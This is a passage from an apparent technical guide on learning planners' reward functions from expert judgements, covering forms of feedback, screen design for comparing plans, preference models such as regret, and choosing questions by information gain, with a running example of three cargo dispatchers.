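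Active-MoSH also looks for plans the expert may have missed. It slightly relaxes one limit and searches for a plan that would improve another outcome, so the expert can decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

To test the system on real treatment plans, Chen and colleagues asked one expert to replan three past cervical cancer cases, with a limit of 30 minutes. The expert had to balance the tumour dose against the doses to five healthy regions. Chen and colleagues rescaled each outcome to run from 0 to 1, divided it by the value for the clinically approved plan, and averaged the six results. The mean score was 1.11 with Active-MoSH, 0.82 with full rankings, and 0.80 with both partial rankings and pairwise comparisons. In one case, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour with a bladder dose of 457.8 centigrays. With Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a bladder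 dose of 436.2 centigrays, but with comparisons struggled to improve on 89.0% and 556.3 centigrays.

That is a large difference, but it comes from one expert and three patients. If the expert used several methods on the same case, practice may have improved the later results. The score is a simple average, so a lower dose to one organ can offset worse tumour coverage. A score above 1 therefore does not mean an oncologist would prefer the plan. In Cagni and colleagues' study, radiotherapy specialists often disagreed even about which plans were acceptable. A stronger test would have several oncologists compare the new plans with the approved ones without knowing which was which.

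Some of the advantage may also have come from how Active-MoSH chose which plans to show. The comparison and ranking methods used a different selection rule. In a simulated test, they improved when they used Active-MoSH's rule but still did worse than Active-MoSH.

Chen and colleagues also studied 21 crowd workers, who chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour. The workers rated each method from 1 to 5:

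| Form of judgement | Seconds per answer | Expressiveness | Mental effort | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and limits | 9.7 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.8 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 3.83 |

The workers found the targets-and-limits method the most expressive and the most tiring, although its lead over partial ranking in expressiveness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Chen and colleagues used only each worker's second attempt for the trust ratings, to reduce the effect of novelty, so a dispatcher using the system for the first time might trust it less.

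A worker could make about three and a half comparisons in the time it took to move one target or limit. When Chen and colleagues adjusted their simulations for these times, comparisons and the basic version of Active-MoSH both reached 97% of the best possible score on an engineering design problem. On a simplified brachytherapy problem, Active-MoSH reached 97% and comparisons reached 77%. However, the times come from judging images, and the extra seconds needed to move a slider matter much less when each plan takes a minute to read.

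### If-then rules

A rule can cover situations that the expert never sees during training. A dispatcher might say, "If the cargo is perishable, avoid any delay over an hour." This rule could affect hundreds of future plans, even if none of the training orders contained perishable cargo. The planning program PGPlanner collects if-then preferences from experts. A team can also turn rules into a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring plans.

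Letting people comment freely is a convenient way to collect rules. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. Participants spent an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds on a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds commenting freely on videos of the robot. When they compared pairs of settings, they completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons before reaching a 30-minute limit. They also found free comments less tiring than comparisons.

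A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a medium distance by default and a larger one when approaching the user. It then converted the rules into decision trees, which choose a setting through a series of yes-or-no questions. The system repeated this process ten times, and another language model selected the version with the fewest structural faults. This check could detect a missing branch but not a rule that misrepresented the user. Occupational therapists separately judged that the results were safe and reflected the users' preferences.

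The comparison method was at a disadvantage because it asked about every pair. Choosing the questions carefully would have reduced their number, though Shankar and colleagues argue that the method would still have been too tiring for these users. The participants were also describing how they wanted a robot to treat them, whereas a dispatcher who states a rule for a whole company may forget exceptions or recite official policy instead of what dispatchers actually do. The team should therefore show the dispatcher a few pairs of plans where the rule changes the outcome, and check that the dispatcher's choices follow the rule.

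### Matching the form to the situation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving. Other forms often matched or outperformed comparisons. Descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar situations, generally gave the best results and were less sensitive to errors. Combining all six forms worked as well as the best single form in one task, but no better than average in another.

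However, a program with access to the correct reward generated all of this feedback. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 examples of each form, regardless of how long a person would need to provide them. For three dispatchers who can give only a few hundred answers, the time each answer takes matters as much as what the model learns from it.

A team can use the practice session to compare two suitable forms of judgement. Each dispatcher spends ten minutes on each form, and the team checks which set of answers better predicts the same dispatcher's choices on a few new pairs. The comparison will be rough, but it may show that one form is too slow or confusing. The following table gives starting points.

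| Situation | Form to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts recognise better plans but cannot explain why | Pairwise comparison, with an "about equal" option | Both plans may be bad |
| Plans take a long time to read and there are several for each problem | Ranking of three to five plans | Arbitrary order in the middle |
| Many of the planner's plans may be unacceptable | Rating with a few clearly described grades | Experts apply different standards |
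| Preferences vary greatly in strength | Comparison with a slider | "Much better" means different things to different experts |
| Experts can repair a plan quickly | Correction | Side effects of the edit look like preferences |
| The planner acts while an expert watches | Takeover | The correction may not suit later steps |
| Outcomes are measurable and experts already use targets | Targets and limits | Exploratory changes look like preferences |
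| Important situations are rare in the training problems | If-then rule, followed by test comparisons | Missing exceptions |

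## Designing the screen on which experts judge plans

An expert can judge only what the screen shows. If a dispatcher compares two cargo flights without seeing the fog forecast for one airfield, the answer will not account for the fog. Layout and wording may matter too, but there is little research on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method of that name (RLHF), calls the design of such interfaces "more of an art than a science".

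### What the expert has to see

Each comparison should first show the starting situation: where the aircraft and crew are, what the cargo is, when it is due and what is forecast. Both plans should start from this same situation. Otherwise a dispatcher may pick the plan with the easier start instead of the better plan.

The screen should show the consequences of each plan, such as the arrival time, the flying hours and the crew's rest, because a bare list of actions leaves the dispatcher to work these out. It should give the most space to the differences between plans. If two schedules share 40 of their 46 steps, the screen can hide the shared steps and line up the six that differ. It still needs a button to show the hidden steps, since a shared refuelling stop that is harmless in one plan may push the crew past its duty limit in the other.

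When outcomes vary, a single run of each plan can mislead the expert, because a risky plan sometimes turns out well. Katz and colleagues showed their expert a group of landings for each option, and a scheduling team can do something similar by simulating both plans under the same ten sets of weather and delays. But a missed connection that happens in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten, so the screen should also give the worst outcome from a much larger set of simulations and how often it occurs.

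### Showing experts what their own rules cost

An earlier design from robotics emphasises the consequences of plans and the differences between them. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked people to draw traffic rules, such as roads, areas to avoid or speed limits, for a transport robot on a map of a factory. The software then showed two paths between the same start and goal: the best path so far, which at first followed all the rules, and an alternative that might break some. The screen gave each path's duration, listed the rules it broke and highlighted them on the map.

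The software treats the cost of a path P as

C(P) = t(P) + w₁φ₁(P) + … + w_dφ_d(P),

where t is the travel time, φ_k counts the map segments on the path that fall under rule k, and w_k is the hidden penalty for each one, in units of time. (For driving along a drawn road, w_k is a bonus instead.) Suppose an alternative is 40 seconds faster but crosses one segment of an area to avoid. Someone who chooses it puts the penalty at 40 seconds or less, and someone who rejects it puts the penalty at 40 seconds or more. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method makes no allowance for slips, so one careless click can rule out the right weights for good.

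Of the 31 participants, most of them from a university engineering faculty, 30 accepted at least one alternative within 20 comparisons. The robot's trips took on average 1.81 times as long under the rules as first drawn as they would have with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the comparisons. The participants had evidently not foreseen how much time their rules would add, and almost half wanted to edit the rules during the comparisons, which the software did not allow.

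However, travel time does not measure satisfaction, and participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout. The screen also showed a number for travel time but not for other factors, such as how uneasy the robot might make pedestrians, and this imbalance may itself have nudged people towards faster paths.

*U-Define* (2026) tested a more recent interface with six professionals, including a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience. Each planned a task from their own work in a session of about an hour. They typed in hard constraints and soft preferences separately, and a language model wrote three plans. A program listed the hard constraints that each plan broke, and another language model rated the plan from one to five stars on the soft preferences. The professionals entered hard constraints quickly but often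 left the soft preferences blank because they found them difficult to put into words. This is a good reason to ask such experts to compare plans instead of filling in a form.

The star ratings were less useful. In a companion study with 12 everyday users, one participant asked how a plan could earn five stars despite breaking hard rules, and five others said the written explanations had little effect on which plan they chose. Participants were also disappointed when the rule checker missed a violation, because they had expected it to catch them all. A screen for collecting judgements should list rule violations if a dependable program can find them, and leave out any machine-generated assessment of the plan's quality.

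### Plans too long to read

A week's schedule for a whole fleet may take half an hour to read, so experts have to work from a summary or an extract. Summaries hide how a total is made up. A schedule with six flights each an hour late and one with a single flight six hours late are both "6 hours late in total". Showing the worst delay beside the total would distinguish them. An extract leaves out what happens afterwards, so experts may not see that a plan looks efficient on Monday because it uses up crew hours that the company needs on Thursday.

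A team can test a summary by asking an expert to judge five to ten pairs of plans from their summaries, then judge the same pairs from the full plans some weeks later. If the verdicts change clearly more often than when the expert judges the same screen twice, the summary leaves out something important. The software can also record which details experts open before they answer, which suggests which details to show first.

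Another option is to show the expert an overview of many plans at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with short videos of simulated robots. A ring-shaped chart groups similar behaviours. The user picks two groups, removes any video that does not belong, and says which group comes closer to the desired behaviour. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairwise comparison.

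That count makes the method look better than it is, because the software turns one decision about groups of five and eight videos into eight preference pairs. In simulations that allowed every method the same number of pairs, groups suggested by the algorithm gave worse results than ordinary pairs. Groups picked by a simulated user gave better results than ordinary pairs, but that difference was not statistically significant. People can also take in a video of a walking robot at a glance, but not a flight schedule.

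### Bringing answers closer to the assumed preference model

An expert who sees only part of a plan could be judging what happens in that part or how well it sets up the rest. Software that learns from these judgements has to assume one or the other. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether displays, training and question wording could bring people's answers closer to whichever preference model the software assumes.

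Under the sum-of-reward model, which most of this research uses, people prefer the extract that collects more reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the one that falls less far short of the best possible decisions. Write V(s) for the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onwards. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the extract + V(end)).

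Both models use the earlier Bradley-Terry formula, where U is the sum of rewards in one model and the negative of the regret in the other.

In an invented example, a van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 at its destination, five moves away. Path A makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. Its reward so far is −1, and the van can still gain 50 − 8 = 42. Path B makes three moves towards the destination, for a reward of −3, and the van can still gain 48. The summed reward is 2 higher for A, so the model that uses it gives A a probability of 0.88 of being preferred. But the best possible total is 41 after A and 45 after B, so A has a regret of 4 and B has none. The regret model therefore gives B a probability of 0.98 of being preferred.

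The two models give identical probabilities for complete plans that have the same start and whose outcomes are certain, because no reward remains to be earned at the end. A team can therefore ignore the distinction if it shows dispatchers whole schedules rather than only Monday. The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the sum of reward implies that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret implies that buying the ticket was a poor decision.

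Their participants were people recruited online, not experts. They learned to drive a van around a grid with known rewards, then compared pairs of paths that were mostly three moves long. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could check how many answers matched each model. They tried three interventions against control groups:

- They displayed each path's sum of reward or its regret beside it, without telling people to use the number.
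- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and to choose by it, using 18 practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The question on the screen then asked for that quantity by a plain name, such as "score so far".
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the sum of reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

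| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Matching answers, control | Matching answers, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Sum of reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | Sum of reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Sum of reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
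| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Sum of reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number had a large effect, but a real team cannot do this because the reward function is what it is trying to learn. Training people on either model, the sum of reward or regret, worked when they judged the same kind of task they had trained on. When they trained on the van and then judged the paths of a spaceship with different rewards, only training on the sum of reward carried over.

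Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue limited the effect of training people on regret. On a seven-point scale, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on the sum of reward. They also felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned. There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's answers already matched the regret model.

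Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for the sum of reward. In a version where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected result of a path, including where it left the van. Instead, it significantly shifted their answers towards the regret model.

Most of the interventions also improved the reward functions the software learned. Training on the sum of reward in the original task did not, probably because too few pairs included a path that reached the destination early. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about such pairs.

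These effects are less certain than the p-values suggest. The tests counted each answer as a separate observation, so ten participants with 50 answers each supplied nearly 500 observations. The researchers also removed 33 of 60 people from the question experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment for poor comprehension or inattention, but a company with only three dispatchers would need to use all of them.

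The most useful result for a small pool of experts may be that the control groups' answers matched regret more often than the sum of reward in all four comparisons in the table. A team that has to use extracts could therefore assume the regret model from the start and skip training its experts. This requires more computation, because the software has to estimate the best possible continuation of every extract.

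### Measuring preferences or shaping them

If changing the question changes the answers, the screen shapes preferences as well as measuring them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people use their reward function to answer, not the function itself. For example, a dispatcher whose values stay the same might rate Monday's schedule highly for its immediate outcomes but poorly for the decision-making behind it.

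This reply works well for the experiments, where the researchers had taught everyone the same rewards. It is weaker for real experts, who have no such list. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. If so, an expert may have no settled preference for the wording to leave unchanged. The paper's evidence comes from ratings used to train language models, where removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A dispatcher who weighs lateness against flying hours every day probably has steadier views than those raters, but perhaps not about a situation that comes up once in ten years.

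Another reason for caution is that a better fit to the model doesn't prove that the planner is learning what the experts want. In the training experiment, people trained on the sum of reward averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. The sum-of-reward group's answers fitted the model better partly because they were following a rule they only half accepted.

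One reasonable rule is to tell experts what to judge but not what to value. "Judge the whole week, not just Monday" clarifies the task, while "put punctuality first" adds the team's own preference to the data. The question should also match the planner's purpose. It could be "Which of these would you rather fly?" for one dispatcher's planner, or "Which of these should the company approve?" for a company standard. The team should record the exact wording, since *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

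### Running the session

The software should randomize which plan appears on the left and the order of the pairs. If a dispatcher tends to pick the left-hand plan when unsure, that habit then adds some noise to the judgments instead of consistently favouring one planner.

The screen should also hide where each plan came from, because the name of the planner or colleague who wrote it could influence the experts. Kompatscher and colleagues kept the reward model's predictions off their screen for the same reason. All plans need the same template, because dispatchers may recognise a colleague's abbreviations. Kompatscher and colleagues did show past answers, to save users from repeating themselves, but a team that repeats pairs to measure self-agreement has to hide those answers.

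The screen needs separate buttons for "about equal" and "cannot judge". "About equal" is evidence that the two plans have similar scores, while "cannot judge" usually means that something is missing from the screen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" and discarded those answers, which removed 27 of the control group's 500 answers in their first training experiment. At that rate, three dispatchers with 75 training judgements each would lose about 12 in total. A tick box for "neither plan is acceptable" is also worth adding, because some of Wilde and colleagues' participants were frustrated at having to choose between two bad paths.

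A short text field can capture reasons that are not clear from an expert's choice alone. Some of the same participants rejected a path because it broke a major rule and a minor one together, although they would have accepted the minor violation alone. The software could not distinguish an objection to the combination from an objection to the minor violation itself. Wilde and colleagues asked for a reason only in every third round, which reduces typing. The field should appear after the expert chooses, so that having to justify the choice does not influence it.

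About an hour is a sensible limit for a session. Wilde and colleagues fitted the instructions, practice and up to 20 comparisons into that time. In the schedule for the three dispatchers, the briefing and the 25 shared pairs alone take about an hour and a half, so the team should split them over two days. If a dispatcher starts answering much faster towards the end of a session, the team should end it.

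Before the experts start judging plans, one person with similar expertise should try the screen on about ten pairs while thinking aloud. This should ideally be a former dispatcher or a supervisor rather than someone who will judge plans later, because practice can change how people use the system. In Wilde and colleagues' study, people who had used the system before drew rules that varied less in how much they slowed the robot. The pilot shows how long an answer takes, which words are ambiguous and what information the expert asks for. If the team then changes the question or the display, it should keep the pilot answers out of the training data.

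## Selecting which plans to show

Each of the three dispatchers has time to compare 65 different pairs of plans for training, but the planner can generate thousands. The team would learn nothing from many of those pairs. For example, if one plan arrives earlier and spends less time in the air, every dispatcher will choose it, however they weigh lateness against flying hours. In active querying, the team chooses each pair by how much it expects to learn from the answer.

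### Scoring a question before asking it

The software starts with a probability distribution over what the expert may want, often a list of several hundred possible weightings, each with a probability. It scores many candidate pairs of plans and shows the expert the pair with the best score. After the expert answers, it multiplies the probability of each weighting by the chance that the expert would give that answer if that weighting were correct. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and scores the candidates again.

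The result depends on how the software scores a pair. Volume removal is one common method. After the multiplication but before the rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. The software picks the question with the largest expected shortfall. Information gain instead measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. If p is the probability of answer A under one weighting, then

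gain = H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the uncertainty of an answer in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose only two weightings are left and they are equally likely. The two methods score three possible questions as follows:

| Chance of answer A under each weighting | Volume removal | Information gain |
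|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

If the probability that the expert answers A is 0.9 under both weightings, the expert will probably answer A, but that answer fits both equally well. If the probabilities are 0.9 under the first weighting and 0.1 under the second, their average is 0.5, so the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. An answer of A then raises the probability of the first weighting from 0.5 to 0.9.

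If both weightings give each answer a probability of 0.5, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the team learns nothing from it. Either answer halves the probability of both weightings, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling then returns both to 0.5. A team that always asked the question with the least predictable answer could therefore spend a whole session collecting random answers.

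In the delivery example, the choice of pair can greatly affect the gain. Suppose the team wants to know whether a dispatcher weights an hour of lateness at 1 or 0.5. The earlier plans A and B trade two hours of lateness against three flying hours. B has a probability of 0.62 under one weight and 0.38 under the other, so the gain is only 0.04 bits. A choice between eight hours of lateness and twelve extra flying hours has the same ratio, but the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the gain is 0.47 bits.

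### Why informative questions are often easy

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the expert two identical plans gives the highest possible volume removal score. Volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the software usually failed to find this top-scoring question and chose a more useful one instead. Even when the options differ, they can be hard to tell apart. For example, a robot learning how fast to move might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

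Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the expert's uncertainty from the software's. A question scores high only if the software cannot predict the answer but the expert can give it confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 randomly chosen sets of weights. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four, with or without an "about equal" button. They then asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. The participants found the information-gain questions easier, and volume removal produced several pairs they could not tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned through information gain.

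Information gain is now a standard choice, and Chen and colleagues used it for the methods they compared with Active-MoSH. However, it identifies easy questions only if the preference model correctly predicts what the expert finds easy. If a dispatcher struggles to compare long schedules, even very different ones, the software will overestimate how much information each answer provides.

A team can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues set a minimum gain for each question, based on factors such as the expert's time, and end the session when no question exceeds its minimum. If the delivery company requires a gain of more than 0.1 bits to justify two minutes of a dispatcher's time, it would ask about the larger trade-off but not about plans A and B.

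Most software chooses each question without considering later ones. *Preference Construction* (2025) instead simulates sequences of future questions before choosing the next. This takes more computing and relies even more on the preference model, because the software has to predict several answers in a row.

### Learning three weights for a landing

The air taxi study by Katz and colleagues applies active querying to a small planning problem. Besides the fixed reward for landing, they set a small penalty for flying backwards, because aircraft in early tests slowed down so much that they reversed. That left three weights to learn from the expert's answers. These must be positive and add up to 1, so any two determine the third.

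The program starts with a sample of possible weightings, spread evenly over the allowed range. For each of the two weightings behind a question, it computes the best policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) and uses it to simulate a group of landings. After the expert chooses a group, the program updates the probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, using the average reward of each group as U, and draws a new sample.

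Katz and colleagues compared whole policies because they wanted landings that look realistic from many starting points, not one good path.

Katz and colleagues tried two rules for picking the two weightings. The first favours weightings that are both likely and far apart. The second picks the pair for which the expert's answer would split the sample most evenly. Both are shortcuts that avoid calculating information gain exactly. The first rule did badly when distance counted for little, probably because the two groups of landings were then too similar to be informative. Once they tuned the importance of distance, the first rule led to faster learning than the second.

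The estimates settled close to the correct weights after about 40 questions. Katz and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for these, including up to 15 seconds to prepare each question, but they didn't time an expert because a program gave the answers. The program used a hidden reward function with exactly the same features as the one being learned, so a perfect match was possible, whereas a real expert may care about something those features leave out.

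Katz and colleagues also made the program give wrong answers at random:

| Wrong answers | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| 10% | Very little |
| 20% | Noticeably slower, but close to the correct weights after about 40 questions |
| 30% | Never approached the correct weights |

Real experts probably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal, where an error does less damage, so the test may overstate the harm from their mistakes. A team can estimate its own experts' error rates by showing them some pairs twice. Someone who errs at random on 10% of questions will give the same answer both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). At error rates of 20% and 30%, this falls to 68% and 58%.

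### Asking while the planner is working

Katz and colleagues asked all their questions before using the finished model. PGPlanner, which Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Preference-Guided Planning*, can instead stop partway through a plan and ask for help. It plans by breaking a large task into smaller ones. For example, it breaks "build a house" into building the foundation, the walls and the roof, and breaks building the foundation into digging, laying reinforcement bars and pouring concrete.

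PGPlanner often has more than one method for breaking down a task. It tries each method for a few steps and scores it. A method scores higher if it leads to a short plan, leaves few goals unmet and fits the rules the expert has already given. PGPlanner turns the scores into probabilities and calculates their entropy, which is highest when all the methods score the same. If the entropy is above 0.5, PGPlanner shows the expert the current situation and prompts them for advice.

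The expert answers with an if-then rule. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, the expert might answer that if there is space on the table, the top block should go there instead of on another stack. The expert decides how general the rule should be, and the program keeps it for later decisions, so one answer can affect many parts of a plan.

Das and colleagues tested PGPlanner on 12 kinds of planning problem, with 10 minutes for each run. They compared it with a planner that received all its rules in advance, one that asked for advice at random moments and one that had no rules. PGPlanner solved the most problems and produced the shortest plans on average. Its rules changed 86.88% of the decisions they applied to, compared with 77.17% for rules given in advance. Experts who write rules in advance can't know which decisions the planner will find difficult, so they may spend time on advice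 it doesn't need.

However, Das and colleagues acted as the expert themselves, and they knew how the program worked. They also measured success by the number of problems solved and the length of the plans. The results show that well-timed advice helps a planner search, but not that a dispatcher would like the plans more.

As the earlier example shows, entropy can also be high because two methods are equally good, in which case the expert's advice changes the plan without improving it. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a robot planner that avoids this by asking about a preference only when it expects the answer to reduce the cost of the whole plan by more than the cost of asking.

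A dispatcher would also have to be available whenever the planner got stuck. For a company with three dispatchers and four hours from each, it may be more practical to save the uncertain decisions from many planning runs and ask about them in one session.

### How many answers active querying saves

Active selection can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed when the reward function is simple. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to control three objects joined by springs. They started with 20 random comparisons and chose 20 more actively. The resulting planner did about as well as one trained on 300 comparisons, producing the preferred result of the two from 101 of 200 starting positions.

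Their selection method multiplies uncertainty by a measure of variety. A pair of nearly identical plans always scores high on uncertainty, so the method also favours pairs whose plans differ from each other and from those already shown. El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried another method that creates new plans during training. It picks a starting position far from the previous ones, then compares the current planner's plan with that of a randomly chosen older planner. This also worked well, but they warn that it can get stuck because it doesn't deliberately explore.

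All the preferences came from a formula that ranked plans by how soon they brought the objects to rest. In each round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues also trained two versions of the planner and kept the better one by the same criterion. In a real project, the expert would have to make that choice too, so the number of questions would be higher than 40.

The number of questions also depends on how fine a distinction the team wants to learn. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), it took 958 random questions to predict preferences with 10% error. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and a second active method reduced it to 413. When the test left out pairs of nearly equal quality, the second active method needed about 50. If three dispatchers answer 65 training questions each, a model could plausibly learn their clear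 preferences, but not how they settle near ties.

Active querying is harder with large neural networks because calculating information gain requires many plausible versions of the reward model, which take a lot of computation to produce. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this computation by tracking uncertainty in only a few of the directions in which the weights can vary. In simulated control tasks, the method needed the same number of answers as four established alternatives, or fewer, and ran much faster.

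Results for language models conflict. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that choosing pairs actively gave almost no benefit over choosing them at random when they trained models with DPO. They suggest that a modern model's own answers are varied enough that it can learn well from a random selection. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports consistent gains from active selection across several prompt sources and training methods.

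The two studies used different selection methods, so both findings could be correct. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and took all the judgements from other models. They also object that active selection made each training cycle about 20 times slower. This matters much less when a dispatcher needs two minutes to read each pair, because the software can use that time to prepare the next question for either possible answer.

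With a small expert pool, active querying is safest when the reward function has only a few weights. If the planner needs a large neural network, the team should compare active and random selection in a simulation before using the experts' time on either.

### Starting from what the team already knows

A team can usually learn something about how dispatchers weigh lateness against flying hours from the company's old schedules. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes how software can use demonstrations like these to set the initial distribution and then refine it with comparisons.

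But demonstrations can also mislead. If none of the old orders contained perishable cargo, the schedules may suggest a weight for it by coincidence. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep a feature's estimated weight if the demonstrations covered the feature well and discard it if they covered it poorly. If a feature seems irrelevant to the task, they set its weight close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the poorly covered features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

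In simulations of a robot arm carrying kitchen objects, this improved the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary active querying. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%. The method also helped in a study with 12 people. However, Merker and colleagues told the participants what the robot should achieve and gave the software the correct list of poorly covered features. In practice, the software would have to infer the list, and in the simulations, errors in the inferred list made the early results worse.

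Merker and colleagues also tried telling people which feature to focus on. This made the questions easier and improved learning in the user study, which had ten questions per task. In simulations with one poorly covered feature, the benefit peaked early and then declined. Someone who thinks only about perishable cargo doesn't reveal how much lateness or flying time they would accept to protect it. A team could tell experts which feature to focus on for the first few questions and then stop.

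The experts' stated limits are also informative, but they may be stricter than the experts' real preferences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper. They compared asking about preferences with showing plans outside the stated request, allowing ten answers for each method. Showing plans described what the traveller would accept better, scoring 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale with one language model and 11.2 points higher with another.

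The travellers in that experiment were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues checked them against 20 people, whose choices matched the simulation 76% of the time. The experiment suggests that if a dispatcher says they'd accept at most an hour's delay, a few questions should still include a plan with a longer delay but a clear advantage. This doesn't apply to hard constraints, such as the legal limit on crew hours.

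### What active querying can get wrong

**Missing features.** Information gain measures uncertainty only among the weightings the team has supplied. Suppose a dispatcher avoids one airfield because the crew's hotel is poor, but the reward function has no feature for hotels. If plans that stop there also tend to arrive earlier, the software will give punctuality too little weight, and more questions will raise the probability it assigns to this mistaken weighting. Katz and colleagues describe choosing the right features as an unsolved problem. The comment field on the screen can help, because the dispatcher may mention the hotel there.

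**Implausible plans.** The most informative plans may be ones nobody would use. Few real orders offer a choice between eight hours of lateness and twelve extra flying hours, and a dispatcher's answer to such a question may not carry over to normal work. Katz and colleagues point out that optimising paths for volume removal does nothing to keep them realistic. They fixed the reward for landing so that every path would at least end on the ground. A scheduling team can draw its questions from valid plans for real past orders.

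The pool should still include some plans with believable mistakes, such as a badly timed refuelling stop. Merker and colleagues cite evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

Questions chosen to be informative are not typical of the planner's work, so a reward model's accuracy on them can be misleading. A model might predict 90% of a dispatcher's choices on ordinary pairs of plans but only slightly more than half on pairs chosen because the answer was uncertain. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) shows that estimates from such a sample can be too high as well as too low.

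*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) separates this problem from overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two errors can partly cancel out, since active querying favours difficult cases and overfitting makes the model look too good. A team can't know in advance how much they will cancel. Statistical reweighting can correct for the selection, but only if every pair had some chance of being chosen, which is not the case when the software always takes the pair with the highest score.

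### Choosing pairs for the three dispatchers

A mixture of random and active questions avoids most of these problems. In the dispatchers' schedule, the 65 training pairs could be divided as follows:

| Pairs per dispatcher | How to choose them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 25 shared | At random from ordinary past orders | Start the distribution and measure agreement |
| 30 new | By information gain, from a pool of valid plans | Learn the weights quickly |
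| 10 new | At random, mixed in with the active questions | Check the reward model |

The software should keep a separate distribution for each dispatcher, because a question that is informative about one may be useless for another. (It could also choose which dispatcher to ask, but only once the team knows how they differ.)

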